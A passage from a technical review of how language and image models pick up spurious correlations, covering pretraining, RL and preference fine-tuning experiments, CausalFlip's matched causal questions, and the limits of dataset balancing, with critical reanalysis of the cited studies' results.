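| 10 million | Mostly surface | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | Mostly surface | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | Mostly surface | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | Mixed, often linguistic | Already switching at 0 |

Models usually needed much less pretraining to detect the linguistic features than to rely on them over surface cues. Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned every model on control tasks in which only one feature predicted the label, and most models scored nearly perfectly, including on new templates. The exceptions were two syntactic features that models needed 100 million words of pretraining to detect. The researchers excluded from the comparison any model that failed the relevant control, so the remaining surface-based answers came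 from models that could have used the linguistic feature.

The switching points are averages over tasks with very different results. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but relied heavily on whether a sentence was in title case. When title case competed with an irregular past-tense verb, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples to learn the linguistic rule, the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100, and those trained on 1 million words never learned it. RoBERTa-base could also ignore the word "the" even when it matched the label in every training example.

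The models differed in more than the amount of pretraining text. Warstadt and colleagues used smaller networks for the smaller text collections to avoid overfitting. RoBERTa-base is their largest network, and it was trained on kinds of text that the others weren't. It is also a single model, so the clearest result in the table depends on one pretraining run. The trend across all five amounts of text makes it likely that pretraining matters, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more text from the effect of larger networks.

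Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's internal activations, which can make features easier or harder to extract. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, prevented this by freezing DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and training only one layer on top of it. In one version of the experiment, inserted words agreed with the label 70% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% of the time in the other. At test time, they always matched a wrong label. The experiment compared ordinary training on both halves together with invariant risk minimisation, which adds a penalty when the classifier would need different adjustments to do its best on each half.

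Across three datasets and three ways of producing the correlation, the penalty raised accuracy on the reversed test by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points and lowered accuracy on data like the training set by 2.2 to 11.7 points. Both classifiers used the same frozen activations, so the ordinary classifier's extra errors on the reversed test can't be due to missing information about the core feature.

### The same test with reinforcement learning

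Developers often follow supervised training with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own text and is given a score for it rather than a correct answer to learn from. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated Lovering and colleagues' test with reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with proximal policy optimisation, which raises the probability of high-scoring text in small steps.

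GPT-2 had to continue film reviews. The reward was higher for positive text if the prompt contained the core feature, and higher for negative text otherwise. A separate classifier scored the text's sentiment. In the *score* task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The core feature was a rating above six, and the misleading pattern was the word "review" before the rating. Cruz and colleagues chose the tasks to cover a wide range of relative extractability.

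With no conflicting prompts in training, the average reward on prompts that contained only one of the two features rose with the relative extractability of the core feature. Cruz and colleagues report statistically significant correlations. The evidence each task needed followed the same order:

| Task, from easiest to hardest core feature | Conflicting share needed for high reward on conflicting prompts |
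|---|---|
| The task with the most extractable core feature | 0% |
| *film_vs_movie* | 1% |
| *score* | 5% |
| *whitespace_count* | 50% |

High reward on conflicting prompts doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned the core feature. A model can learn that the misleading pattern alone calls for negative text without learning what calls for positive text. The training data never included prompts with the core feature alone, and results on these prompts were mixed. More counterexamples improved the reward on them in *score*, but mostly not in the tasks with harder features.

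In *whitespace_count*, reward on prompts with both features fell sharply when the evidence against the pattern was strong. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. This is plausible because, at a conflicting share of 50%, only a quarter of the training prompts call for positive text, so always writing negative text earns a high reward on the other three-quarters. The high reward on conflicting prompts in this task may therefore come from ignoring both features.

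Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs that scored poorly on prompts with neither feature, because they judged that training had failed. Developers would discard such models too, but this means the results describe only successful runs. Cruz and colleagues found similar results with a larger GPT-2, though both versions are far smaller than current models. Redwood Research's feature ratings from probes and from fine-tuning agreed only partly, so a ranking from one training method may not hold for another.

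### Three training methods at 10% and 90%

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) used larger models and more realistic tasks in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, using three methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce a chosen response word by word. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a better and a worse response to the same prompt, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse, compared with the model before training. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a good or bad label for each response, and weighs gains and losses with a function adapted from Kahneman and Tversky's theory of decisions under risk.

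Each dataset came in two versions, with the planted regularity in 10% or 90% of the examples. Training three models on both versions of nine datasets with three methods produced 162 trained models. The table gives accuracy in percent at 10% and then at 90%, averaged over the three Llama models.

| Task | Planted regularity | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | Correct solutions contain "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
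| | All answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions about a passage | Correct answers contain a set keyword | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| | Correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| | The answer is in the last 70% of the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| | The chosen response is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
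| Writing under constraints | Word limit, with a set word ending each sentence | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| | One forbidden word, with a set word ending each sentence | 0.0 → 0.0 | 11.9 → 13.3 | 0.2 → 0.6 |
| | Responses use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

Of the 27 averages, 13 rose, 12 fell and two stayed at zero. The largest fall, 35.7 points, came from SFT on the "no answer" data. The largest rise, 10.5 points, also came from SFT, on the arithmetic problems with a narrow range of answers. All three models improved there, with the 70-billion-parameter model going from 62.2% to 75.8%.

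Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are relatively robust in arithmetic, while SFT does better on questions about a passage. This conclusion reflects which method scored higher, not which one best resisted the misleading pattern. On the passage questions, SFT scored highest at 10%, but its scores also fell the most. In arithmetic, SFT scored lowest, but its scores rose the most.

The training settings may explain much of the difference between methods. SFT used three passes through the data, compared with one for DPO and KTO, and its learning rate was about seven times DPO's and four times KTO's. On the four passage datasets at the 10% level, DPO's averages all lie between 30.5% and 31.1% and KTO's between 30.2% and 31.1%, even though the training data differed. DPO and KTO probably barely changed the models, giving them little opportunity to learn a shortcut. Scores from before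 fine-tuning would show whether this is true, but the results don't include any.

The methods also received different evidence from the same data. SFT trains only on chosen responses, which often contain a date, and never on wrong answers without one. DPO and KTO also train on the rejected responses, which link the absence of a date to being wrong.

### Accuracy is the wrong measurement here

The evaluation measures accuracy, not whether the models picked up the planted habit. A model could rely on the habit strongly, adding a year to every answer, and still be right. It would be more direct to count the dates in answers that don't call for one, or to compare the probability of the same answer with and without a date.

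Several of the planted patterns are also not purely spurious. In the published example from the date dataset, the question is when a motorcycle racer made a championship debut, so the correct response has to include a date. If selecting responses with dates also selects questions that begin with "when", the 90% version has a different mix of questions from the 10% version. Similarly, the word-limit example includes an explicit instruction to end each sentence with "upon", so a correct response has to use that word.

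The published example restricts the arithmetic answers to small numbers by adding a step to the problem. The original answer is 20, and the altered prompt includes an instruction to divide it by 20. The chosen solution does the division, while the rejected one stops just before it. The manipulation therefore changes the range of answers, but also the prompt, the number of steps and the difference between right and wrong solutions. Practice with longer problems might explain why SFT improved. If the models had learned to answer only with numbers from 1 to 5, their accuracy on ordinary problems should have dropped sharply.

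The "no answer" dataset comes closest to directly teaching the wrong task. Ninety percent of its examples train the model not to answer, and the model then answers badly. This can happen even if no feature of the input is predictive.

Only one model was trained for each combination, so a change of a point or two could be variation between runs and supports no conclusion in either direction. Scores near zero have almost no room to fall. Even the 11.9% average for DPO with a forbidden word comes almost entirely from the smallest model, which scored 34.0% while the other two scored 1.3% or less. The falls on the "no answer" data and the SFT rise in arithmetic are probably real, because they are large and appear in all three SFT models.

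Testing only two levels can't show the shape of a curve, because a flat line, a hump in the middle and a steady slope can all have similar endpoints. The tests also stopped at 90%, short of the 100% level where several of the curves in image models fell fastest.

### Sweeping the share of examples and the number of tokens

Mateos Salles and colleagues varied prevalence and strength in the token experiments described earlier, but kept the agreement rate at 100%. They altered 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the texts in one class, inserting either a single token or enough tokens to equal 5% or 10% of the text's original length.

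The effect of adding more tokens depended heavily on the size of the LoRA adapter. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between film reviews with and without the tokens. The model had 335 million parameters, and half of the reviews in one class contained the tokens.

| Inserted token | Rank 1, one token | Rank 1, 10% of text | Rank 64, one token | Rank 64, 10% of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
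| Dates | 4.2 | 11.5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Country names | 0.7 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| HTML tags | 0.7 | 9.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |

Using more tokens raised the gap by 7 to 9 points at rank 1 and by at most 1.5 points at rank 64. Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that the type of token doesn't matter, which is roughly true at rank 64, but at rank 1 a single date produced about six times the gap of a single country name. The token's position in the text made almost no difference.

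The gap fell from 20.1 points after 500 training steps to 5.3 after 30,000 for a 22-million-parameter model at rank 1, with dates making up 10% of the text. As with the effect of rank, the model may have come to rely less on the dates, or it may have become better at classifying reviews without them.

Mateos Salles applied the same design to images in a 2026 thesis, *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*. The task was to classify CIFAR-10 photographs using the image encoder of CLIP, a network pretrained on pictures and their captions. Each of the ten classes had its own patch, which appeared on a varying share of that class's training images. The table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between test images with and without patches.

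| Share of training images with a patch | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 64 | Frozen encoder, last layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 25% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 75% | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 100% | 77.2 | 87.8 | 16.7 |

An experiment with only the 5% and 75% settings would have shown a rise of three or four points but not the collapse. The sweep doesn't show where between 75% and 100% the collapse begins.

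The encoder may have used the patches even in the rows up to 75%, where the gaps were small, because patches can add little to the accuracy of a network that is already accurate without them. In the 100% row, the gap of 87.8 points means that the rank-64 network correctly classified at most 12.2% of the images without patches, close to the 10% expected from guessing. When all the training images of just one class had patches, the rank-64 gap was 10.0 points, and with five such classes it was 50.0. These gaps match the patched classes' share of the test images, as we would expect if the network could no longer recognise those classes without their patches.

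The frozen encoder was much less affected at 100%, with a gap of 16.7 points. Its last layer could use the patches only to the extent that the pretrained activations already represented them, whereas LoRA could change the activations themselves. When Mateos Salles instead fine-tuned all of CLIP to match images with captions such as "An image of a dog", the gap was usually below a tenth of a point, even when every training image in the affected class had a patch. Mateos Salles attributes this to the captions, which don't mention the patch and so give each image a target that the patch can't change. But a caption that names the class is still a label, and the patch predicts it just as well, so the explanation needs a direct test.

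## Matching confounded examples with causal ones

A model that learns to ignore a planted date or a coloured patch may still be unable to tell a cause from a correlation. Testing this requires both *confounded instances*, in which two things are correlated because a third influences both, and *causal instances*, in which one of the two causes the other. The two kinds must be *matched*, meaning alike in wording, frequency and the size of the association, so that only the causal structure differs.

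### One pair in full

Suppose a machine has a lamp, a heater and a fan. A model receives one of two descriptions and must predict whether switching the heater on by hand would make the fan more likely to run.

| | Confounded instance | Causal instance |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The lamp controls the heater, and the lamp controls the fan. | The heater controls the lamp, and the lamp controls the fan. |
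| Heater and fan in the same state | 82% of the time | 82% of the time |
| Fan runs after someone switches the heater on | 50% of the time | 82% of the time |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

In both machines, each part is on half the time. A controlled part copies the part that controls it 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The heater and the fan agree when both controlled parts copy or both do the opposite, which happens 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Each combination of the three parts' states occurs as often in one machine as in the other, so telling the machines apart requires the description or an intervention, even with an endless record of their behaviour.

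The two descriptions contain the same words the same number of times, so a classifier that only counts words can't separate them. One that uses word order could still succeed by checking whether the lamp or the heater comes first. The experimenter must therefore rotate the three roles among the parts and write half the pairs with a verb that reverses the order, as in "the lamp responds to the heater". The training set must also contain equal numbers of confounded and causal descriptions.

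### CausalFlip

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about triples of events, X, Y and Z. Each of its three datasets has a base structure and an opposite one.

| Dataset | Base structure | Opposite structure | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Z causes X and Y | X causes Y | Does X cause Y? | Does Z cause both X and Y? |
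| Chain | X causes Y, which causes Z | X causes Z | Does X directly cause Z? | Does X raise Y, which raises Z? |
| Collider | X and Y each cause Z | X causes Y | Does X cause Y? | Do X and Y each cause Z? |

The correct answers to the two questions are no and then yes under every base structure, and the reverse under every opposite structure. The first question also mentions the third event as background so that the two questions read alike. A *collider* is a common effect of two causes.

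One base triple in the confounder dataset is umbrella sales, traffic jams and monsoon season. The monsoon causes both umbrella sales and traffic jams, but umbrella sales don't cause traffic jams. An opposite triple is typing practice, typing speed and city budget week, where practice does cause speed and budget week causes neither. Without the opposite triples, a model could answer every question from its form alone. For each causal structure, half the pairs use questions and half use statements for the model to judge.

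One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set. A model that reuses the answer it learned for the most similar training question will therefore get the test question wrong. Wang, Zhu and Li trained Llama-3.2-3B in three ways and tested it on 1,000 questions per dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
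| None on these questions | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Written reasoning, then the answer | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Written reasoning, gradually dropped from the loss | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

They conclude that answer-only training fails because it relies on similarity of meaning, and that supervised reasoning steps ground the answers in causal structure. The gains from reasoning steps are large and clear. The gap between the two kinds of reasoning training is clear only for chains, and it might not recur in another run because they used one fixed seed.

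They also put the same irrelevant passage before the reasoning steps in the training examples. Accuracy fell by an average of 16.1 points with ordinary reasoning training and 9.2 points with the gradual version. They take the smaller fall as evidence of less reliance on surface meaning. But the gradual method drops the earliest tokens from the loss first, and those tokens are the irrelevant passage, so the smaller fall may instead reflect less training on reproducing that passage.

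### The twin in the training set

The answer-only scores suggest that the model rarely copied the twin's answer. A model that always copied it would score 0%. A model that copied on a share c of the confounder questions and otherwise kept its original 52.9% accuracy would score (1 − c) · 52.9%, so the observed 52.4% implies that c is about 1%. Copying may have been more common if training also improved other answers, but the scores give no direct sign of this. The small LoRA adapter may have learned very little.

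A learner could also score 100% on the same split by finding the most similar training question and giving the opposite answer, without knowing anything about monsoons or typing. The training set contains no direct examples of this rule, since each pair contributes only one question. But a developer who tried many methods and kept the one with the best test score could still end up favouring one that uses it.

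*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) describes a similar leak. Leave-one-out cross-validation tests each example on a model trained on all the others. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, holding out a positive leaves 49.5% positives in the training set, and holding out a negative leaves 50.5%. A dummy predictor that outputs the negative of that percentage therefore ranks every positive above every negative, whatever the data. On random data, logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.23 instead of the fair value of 0.5, because its predictions are pulled towards the training average. Austin and colleagues fixed the problem by also removing one training example with the opposite label, which keeps the percentage constant.

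For CausalFlip, the equivalent would be another test set of whole pairs, with neither question in training. If a model did better on these than on the usual test questions, the usual questions' twins in the training data would be misleading it. If it did worse, it would be exploiting the flip or something else it had learned from the twins.

The second possibility is quite likely for the models trained on written reasoning. The reasoning steps include statements about the causal structure, such as that no causal path leads from X to Y. A model that learned this about umbrella sales and traffic jams could recall it when asked whether the monsoon causes both. Because each dataset has only two structures, ruling out one establishes the other. Part of the 89% may therefore reflect recall of causal facts from training, which goes beyond matching words but doesn't require working out the structure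 of new events.

The base and opposite triples also differ in more than causal structure. In the published examples, the monsoon is obviously connected with umbrellas and traffic, while city budget week has no obvious connection with typing. If most triples are like these, a model can answer the questions by checking whether the third event seems related to the others and combining that with the form of the question. The typing triple includes an unrelated event so that its questions match the monsoon questions in form and length, but that event also introduces this difference in relatedness.

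### Equal counts and unequal examples

Equal numbers of confounded and causal instances don't guarantee equal information. Suppose the heater in the causal machine controlled the fan through a single link that copies 90% of the time. The heater and the fan would then agree 90% of the time, compared with 82% in the confounded machine, and the heater's state would carry 0.53 bits of information about the fan's instead of 0.32. A model could use this difference in correlation strength to distinguish causal instances from confounded ones. A single link that copies 82% of the time would match two links that each copy 90% of the time.

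Examples can also differ in difficulty. Joshi and colleagues built two training sets from the MNLI sentence pairs, one in which the two sentences shared most of their words and one in which they shared few. Each set had equal numbers of every label, so word overlap did not predict the label. Models trained on the high-overlap set still did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially when the second sentence followed from the first. Inferring this in a high-overlap pair may only require the fact that "whole" and "entire" mean the same, while a low-overlap pair may require the fact that northern Canada is cold. Balancing the labels did not train the models to make the second kind of inference.

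Balancing usually also removes data. Suppose a training set of 1,000 examples has two labels and two versions of a pattern, with groups of 475, 25, 25 and 475. Cutting every group to 25 leaves 100 examples. If the model trained on them is worse at the task, the cause may be the balance or the loss of 900 examples. The experiment therefore needs a control set of 100 random examples that keeps the original correlation, with about 47 or 48 from each large group and 2 or 3 from each small one. Comparing models trained on the control and balanced sets shows the effect of balance at a fixed size, and comparing models trained on the control and full sets shows the effect of size.

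Removing images to balance a dataset can make a classifier less accurate. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) cut COCO, a set of photographs with labelled objects, from 22,826 training images to 6,156 so that each object appeared about equally often with men and women. Their object classifier's mean average precision, an overall measure of how well it finds the right labels, fell from 58.2 to 48.2. When they instead let an object appear up to twice as often with one gender as with the other, they kept 15,473 images and the classifier scored 56.2.

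Weighting avoids discarding anything. Each example gets the weight

P(label) · P(pattern) / P(label and pattern together)

In the set of 1,000, the weight is 0.53 for each aligned example and 10 for each conflicting one. All the examples remain, but the 50 conflicting ones carry half the total weight. A weighted average over this set is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 190 examples. Weighting may also do little for large networks, as on CelebA.

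### Leftover cues

Wang, Zhu and Li looked for further cues in CausalFlip by counting how often each event appeared in each category, since an event such as the sale of some product might appear mostly in base triples. They also used a separate language model to find questions that closely resembled many others. They repeatedly replaced the worst cases, which reduces the cues that these two checks can detect. It would also be useful to train a classifier on the event names alone, which should score no better than chance if the names contain no cues.

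One misleading cue can hide another. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) reports training language models further on text about fictional events. The models inferred that the event mentioned first was the cause. After the researchers added paraphrases that randomised the order of mention, the models instead treated whichever event happened first as the cause of what followed.

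The names of the events may be the hardest cue to remove. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced names such as "smoking" and "cancer" in existing causal questions with placeholders, keeping the causal graph and the probabilities the same. On questions about interventions from the benchmark CLadder, this lowered the average accuracy of five small models from 61.8% to 54.2%, and of nine larger ones from 64.2% to 57.5%. The small models lost 21.3 points on stories about vaccines and 12.1 on stories about smoking. The drop disappeared on questions that had already used invented words.

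These results suggest that the models answered partly from what they had already learned about vaccines and smoking. But the placeholders also made some questions less clear. In one published example, "drinking coffee" became "X₂ coffee" in the question while "drink coffee" stayed elsewhere in the text, which hides that both phrases mean the same thing. The larger drops on two other benchmarks, such as from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS, are weaker evidence of a shortcut because those questions depend on common knowledge, which a reader can't apply without knowing what things the question is about. Yu and Zhou tested only open-weight models and didn't train them on causal questions, so scores might fall less for a stronger or specially trained model.

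### Matching on a common effect

Matching can create the kind of correlation it is meant to remove if it selects cases by a common effect of two causes. Suppose a heater and a fan are each on half the time, independently, and an alarm sounds whenever at least one is on. Overall, the heater and fan are uncorrelated. But when the alarm sounds, the fan is always on if the heater is off, and on only half the time if the heater is on.

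An experimenter could easily do this by matching examples on a trained model's confidence to make them equally difficult. Confidence depends on both the core feature and the spurious pattern. In the earlier two-input calculation, the log-odds were 2x ± 2.94, where x was the core reading and the pattern determined the sign. Among examples with log-odds of 3 for the correct label, aligned ones have a core reading of 0.03 and conflicting ones have 2.97. The experimenter would be comparing birds that are almost impossible to make out with unusually clear ones. A model trained without the pattern would give a safer measure of difficulty.

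The label itself can be a common effect. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes tasks by the direction of causation. The digit in an image determines the pixels, whereas the text of a product review helps determine whether readers vote it helpful.

Suppose half the reviews in a dataset are detailed and half are brief. Independently, half come from a website whose readers vote generously and whose software leaves a mark in the text, so the website confounds the mark and the votes. Each of the four combinations of detail and source initially makes up 25% of the data. Balancing then weights the reviews to make votes and marks independent.

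| Review | Helpful votes before balancing | Share of data after balancing | Helpful votes after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, marked | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Brief, marked | 50% | 33.3% | 25% |
| Detailed, unmarked | 50% | 33.3% | 75% |
| Brief, unmarked | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |

After balancing, marked and unmarked reviews each get helpful votes half the time, so the mark alone doesn't predict the votes. But balancing also makes the mark and detail, previously independent, correlated. Only a third of the marked reviews are detailed, compared with two-thirds of the unmarked ones. The mark also still improves predictions when combined with the text. Among detailed reviews, it raises the chance of a helpful vote from 75% to 100%, so an accurate model will keep using it.

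Schrouff and colleagues found signs of this problem when they planted marks in Amazon reviews and fine-tuned BERT to predict the votes. On test data where votes and marks were unrelated, balancing the two in the training data raised accuracy on the worst group from 9.2% to 39.9%, but overall accuracy was still only 58.3%. They also tried a penalty that made the model's output independent of the mark. With enough of it, a model trained on the original data had nearly the same accuracy however strongly votes and marks were correlated in the test data. When the model was trained on balanced data, moderate amounts of the penalty made accuracy vary more. The penalty is based on the assumption that the useful part of the text is unrelated to the mark, and balancing had made that false.

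### Why balancing one pattern may not remove reliance

Balancing did work in the simplest image task that Schrouff and colleagues tried. They trained a network to sort images of digits into low and high, with red or blue noise added at the top of each image. When colour was correlated with the label in the training data, the network's accuracy was 71.7% on uncorrelated test images and 38.0% on the worst group. After balancing, these figures rose to 88.0% and 83.6%, and the researchers could no longer recover the colour from the network's activations.

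They prove that balancing is enough if two conditions hold and the model learns the best predictor for the balanced data. The first condition is that, given the pattern, everything in the input outside the core feature carries no further information about the label or the core feature. The second is that, given the label, the core feature carries no information about the pattern. The review example violates the second condition, and two more experiments with digits violated the first.

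In one experiment, they added a green cross whose position also correlated with the label, and balanced only the colour. Accuracy was 64.7% on test images where neither pattern was informative. In the other, the noise had one colour if the digit was high or the attribute they were balancing was present, and a second colour otherwise. The four combinations of digit and attribute were equally common, but the second colour still appeared only with low digits. A network that learned this rule would misclassify every high digit of that colour in the test images, which would explain the 0.0% accuracy on the worst group.

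Wang, Zhao and colleagues had found the problem of the second pattern in photographs. They trained a classifier to guess whether a picture showed a man or a woman from its activity labels, such as "cooking". Balancing the imSitu dataset lowered this classifier's accuracy from 68.3% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. When it guessed from an activity classifier's predictions instead, balancing lowered its accuracy only from 76.9% to 74.8%. They suggest that the activity classifier used unlabelled things in the pictures that correlate with gender. If children often appear in cooking scenes and appear more often with women, a classifier may use children as a sign of cooking, even when equal numbers of men and women cook.

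A balanced pattern can attract weight even without a second pattern. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, analysed linear regression with more core inputs than training examples, where the core inputs determine the target exactly. As in the earlier linear models, training picks the smallest weights that fit the data. If the training examples' core inputs are at right angles to one another, their formula for the weight on the pattern becomes

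w = Σ(sᵢyᵢ / Lᵢ) / (1 + Σ(sᵢ² / Lᵢ))

where sᵢ is the pattern, yᵢ the target and Lᵢ the squared size of the core inputs in example i. Take four examples, one for each combination of s = ±1 and y = ±1. If all four have the same L, the top of the fraction is zero and the model ignores the pattern. If L is 1 for the two aligned examples and 4 for the two conflicting ones, w is 1.5/3.5, or 0.43. The counts are perfectly balanced, but the aligned examples have a fainter core feature, and the model can fit them with smaller weights if it uses the pattern. Khani and Liang prove more generally that no condition on the patterns and targets alone settles whether a model would do better without the pattern. The answer also depends on the core inputs.

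They also show that removing one spurious feature can increase reliance on another. In one of their examples, a model fits a target of 2 by putting a weight of ⅔ on each of three inputs, one core and two spurious. Without the second spurious input, the weight on the first spurious input rises to 1. They found a small effect of this kind in photographs, where the model had to detect lipstick and the spurious feature was earrings. Removing information about hair colour lowered accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick from 37.0% to 33.3%.

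Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) point out in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing more features has a limit. In a training set where "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative, no single word predicts the label, but a model can still memorise the four word pairs and then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing the pairs as well would require examples in which "very good" is negative, which would leave nothing about sentiment to learn.

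Despite these failures, balancing often reduces a model's reliance on spurious patterns, though an experimenter has to measure how much remains. Schrouff and colleagues balanced hair colour against gender in a task of detecting blond hair in portraits, which raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%. *CLIP the Bias* (2024) reports that balanced data reduced the tendency of CLIP models to favour "man" or "woman" for images regardless of evidence, and that the last 10% of training heavily influenced this.

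### Features that a model should use

Whether a model's reliance on a feature should fall to zero depends on the feature. Joshi and colleagues compare a film director's name in a review with the word "not", both of which may correlate with a label in the training data. Replacing the director's name shouldn't change the sentiment a model predicts, but removing "not" often should.

They distinguish the two with a pair of probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that, in an example with both the feature and the label, replacing the feature would change the label. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that, in an example with neither, adding the feature would produce the label. A director's name scores low on both. The word "not" is often necessary for two sentences to contradict each other, because the contradiction disappears without it, but it isn't sufficient,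 because adding it to an unrelated sentence doesn't create a contradiction.

A model's output should stay the same when only an irrelevant feature changes, such as the director's name. This property, called *invariance*, is the wrong target for a feature that is necessary but insufficient, such as word overlap. Erasing the irrelevant "!!" described earlier was safe, but when Joshi and colleagues erased information about word overlap from a model's activations, its accuracy fell sharply on pairs of overlapping sentences where one doesn't follow from the other.

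The two probabilities don't capture every case. Suppose a label is positive when exactly one of two features is present. Adding or removing either feature always flips the label, so each counts as fully necessary and fully sufficient, although neither feature alone predicts the label.

Frequencies in a dataset can't tell us which kind of feature we have. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows this with a small grammar that generates restaurant reviews. In one version, reviews of pizza are mostly positive and reviews of sushi mostly negative. The food predicts the sentiment, but swapping "pizza" for "sushi" doesn't change whether a review is favourable. In another version, these four forms are equally common:

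| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious | Positive |
| The pizza was not delicious | Negative |
| The pizza was greasy | Negative |
| The pizza was not greasy | Positive |

Here "not" and "delicious" each appear equally often in positive and negative reviews. Neither word predicts the sentiment alone, yet changing either one reverses it. A test for correlations would flag "pizza" in the first version and pass "not" in the second. It would also flag "delicious" in any ordinary set of reviews, where people rarely write "not greasy" as praise. Eisenstein concludes that someone has to supply knowledge of the task to decide which correlations are spurious.

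In the machine with the lamp, the heater and the fan, the correlation between heater and fan is a necessary but insufficient feature. Suppose each description also reported how often the two agree, and in some machines they agreed only half the time, as expected by chance. In those machines, switching on the heater would not affect the fan. A model trained to ignore the correlation would miss this, and a model that always followed it would get the confounded machine wrong. The correct answer depends on the correlation only when the heater controls the lamp.

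## What these experiments can show about causal reasoning

If a classifier gives the same answer whatever background is behind the bird, this low reliance on the background doesn't by itself show that the model has learned what makes a waterbird a waterbird. Even if the training set had many counterexamples, the result also doesn't show that counterexamples teach models to tell causes from correlations.

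These experiments can show what causes a model's predictions to change, which is different from showing that the model reasons about causes. If an experimenter swaps the background and the prediction changes, the swap caused the change. Causal reasoning concerns causes and effects in the world, such as whether the fan will run if someone switches on the heater. A bird classifier only has to name the bird, so it can pass every background swap without representing any cause or effect in the world.

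### Low reliance without understanding

A model may ignore a pattern because the pattern is hard to detect, like the continent in Animals vs. Plants. We can't judge how well a network understands animals and plants from the fact that it ignores the continent, and it might rely on the continent again if a watermark named it. An experimenter can test whether a pattern is too hard to detect by training another model on data where only that pattern predicts the label, much as Warstadt and colleagues did with their control tasks. If the second model learns the pattern easily, the original model ignored it for some other reason.

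A model may also ignore one pattern because it relies on another. With the digit images of Schrouff and colleagues, experimenters who varied only the colour of the noise could have seen the model's reliance on it fall to zero and missed the green cross, which still correlated with the label. Invariance to a planted pattern is evidence only about changes in that pattern, so experimenters have to test other changes separately.

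### When a model ought to use the pattern

High reliance on a spurious pattern doesn't show a lack of understanding either. In the earlier log-odds calculation, the best possible predictor used the pattern and got most conflicting examples wrong. *Entangled by Design* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic case. A model predicts how well a hospital's patients will recover, using measurements that reflect both their health and an offset from the hospital's equipment. Demographic factors affect both recovery and which ward a patient goes to, and the ward determines which equipment takes the measurement. The model never sees the demographics, so the equipment offset is its only clue to them.

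Suppose recovery is the sum of a health score and a demographic factor, each with variance 1, and the offset also has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the demographic factor. A model that uses only the health score has an average squared error of 1, because the demographic factor is unexplained. Using the offset as well cuts the error to 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, so even someone who knew the whole causal structure would use it to predict recovery.

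Suppose the model is then used at a hospital whose equipment reads 1.5 units higher. Every prediction is off by a further 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2, and the average squared error rises to 0.36 + 1.2², or 1.8. Ignoring the offset would have been better, but someone who knew about the new equipment could do better still by subtracting 1.5, which brings the error back to 0.36. If the new hospital assigned its equipment at random, the offset would carry no information and should get no weight. The right amount of reliance on the offset therefore depends on what has changed, and a model that captures the causes would adjust its reliance accordingly.

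Vlontzos and colleagues studied *in-context learners*, which receive labelled examples as part of their input and predict new cases without any change to their weights. One was ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. The other was TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to make predictions from tables. For each, they measured how much the prediction moved when they swapped only the spurious part of the input, divided by how much it moved when they swapped only the causal part. For ridge regression with one input of each kind, they prove that

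ratio = α² / (α² + λ) · ρ_S / ρ_C · (1 + λ)κ

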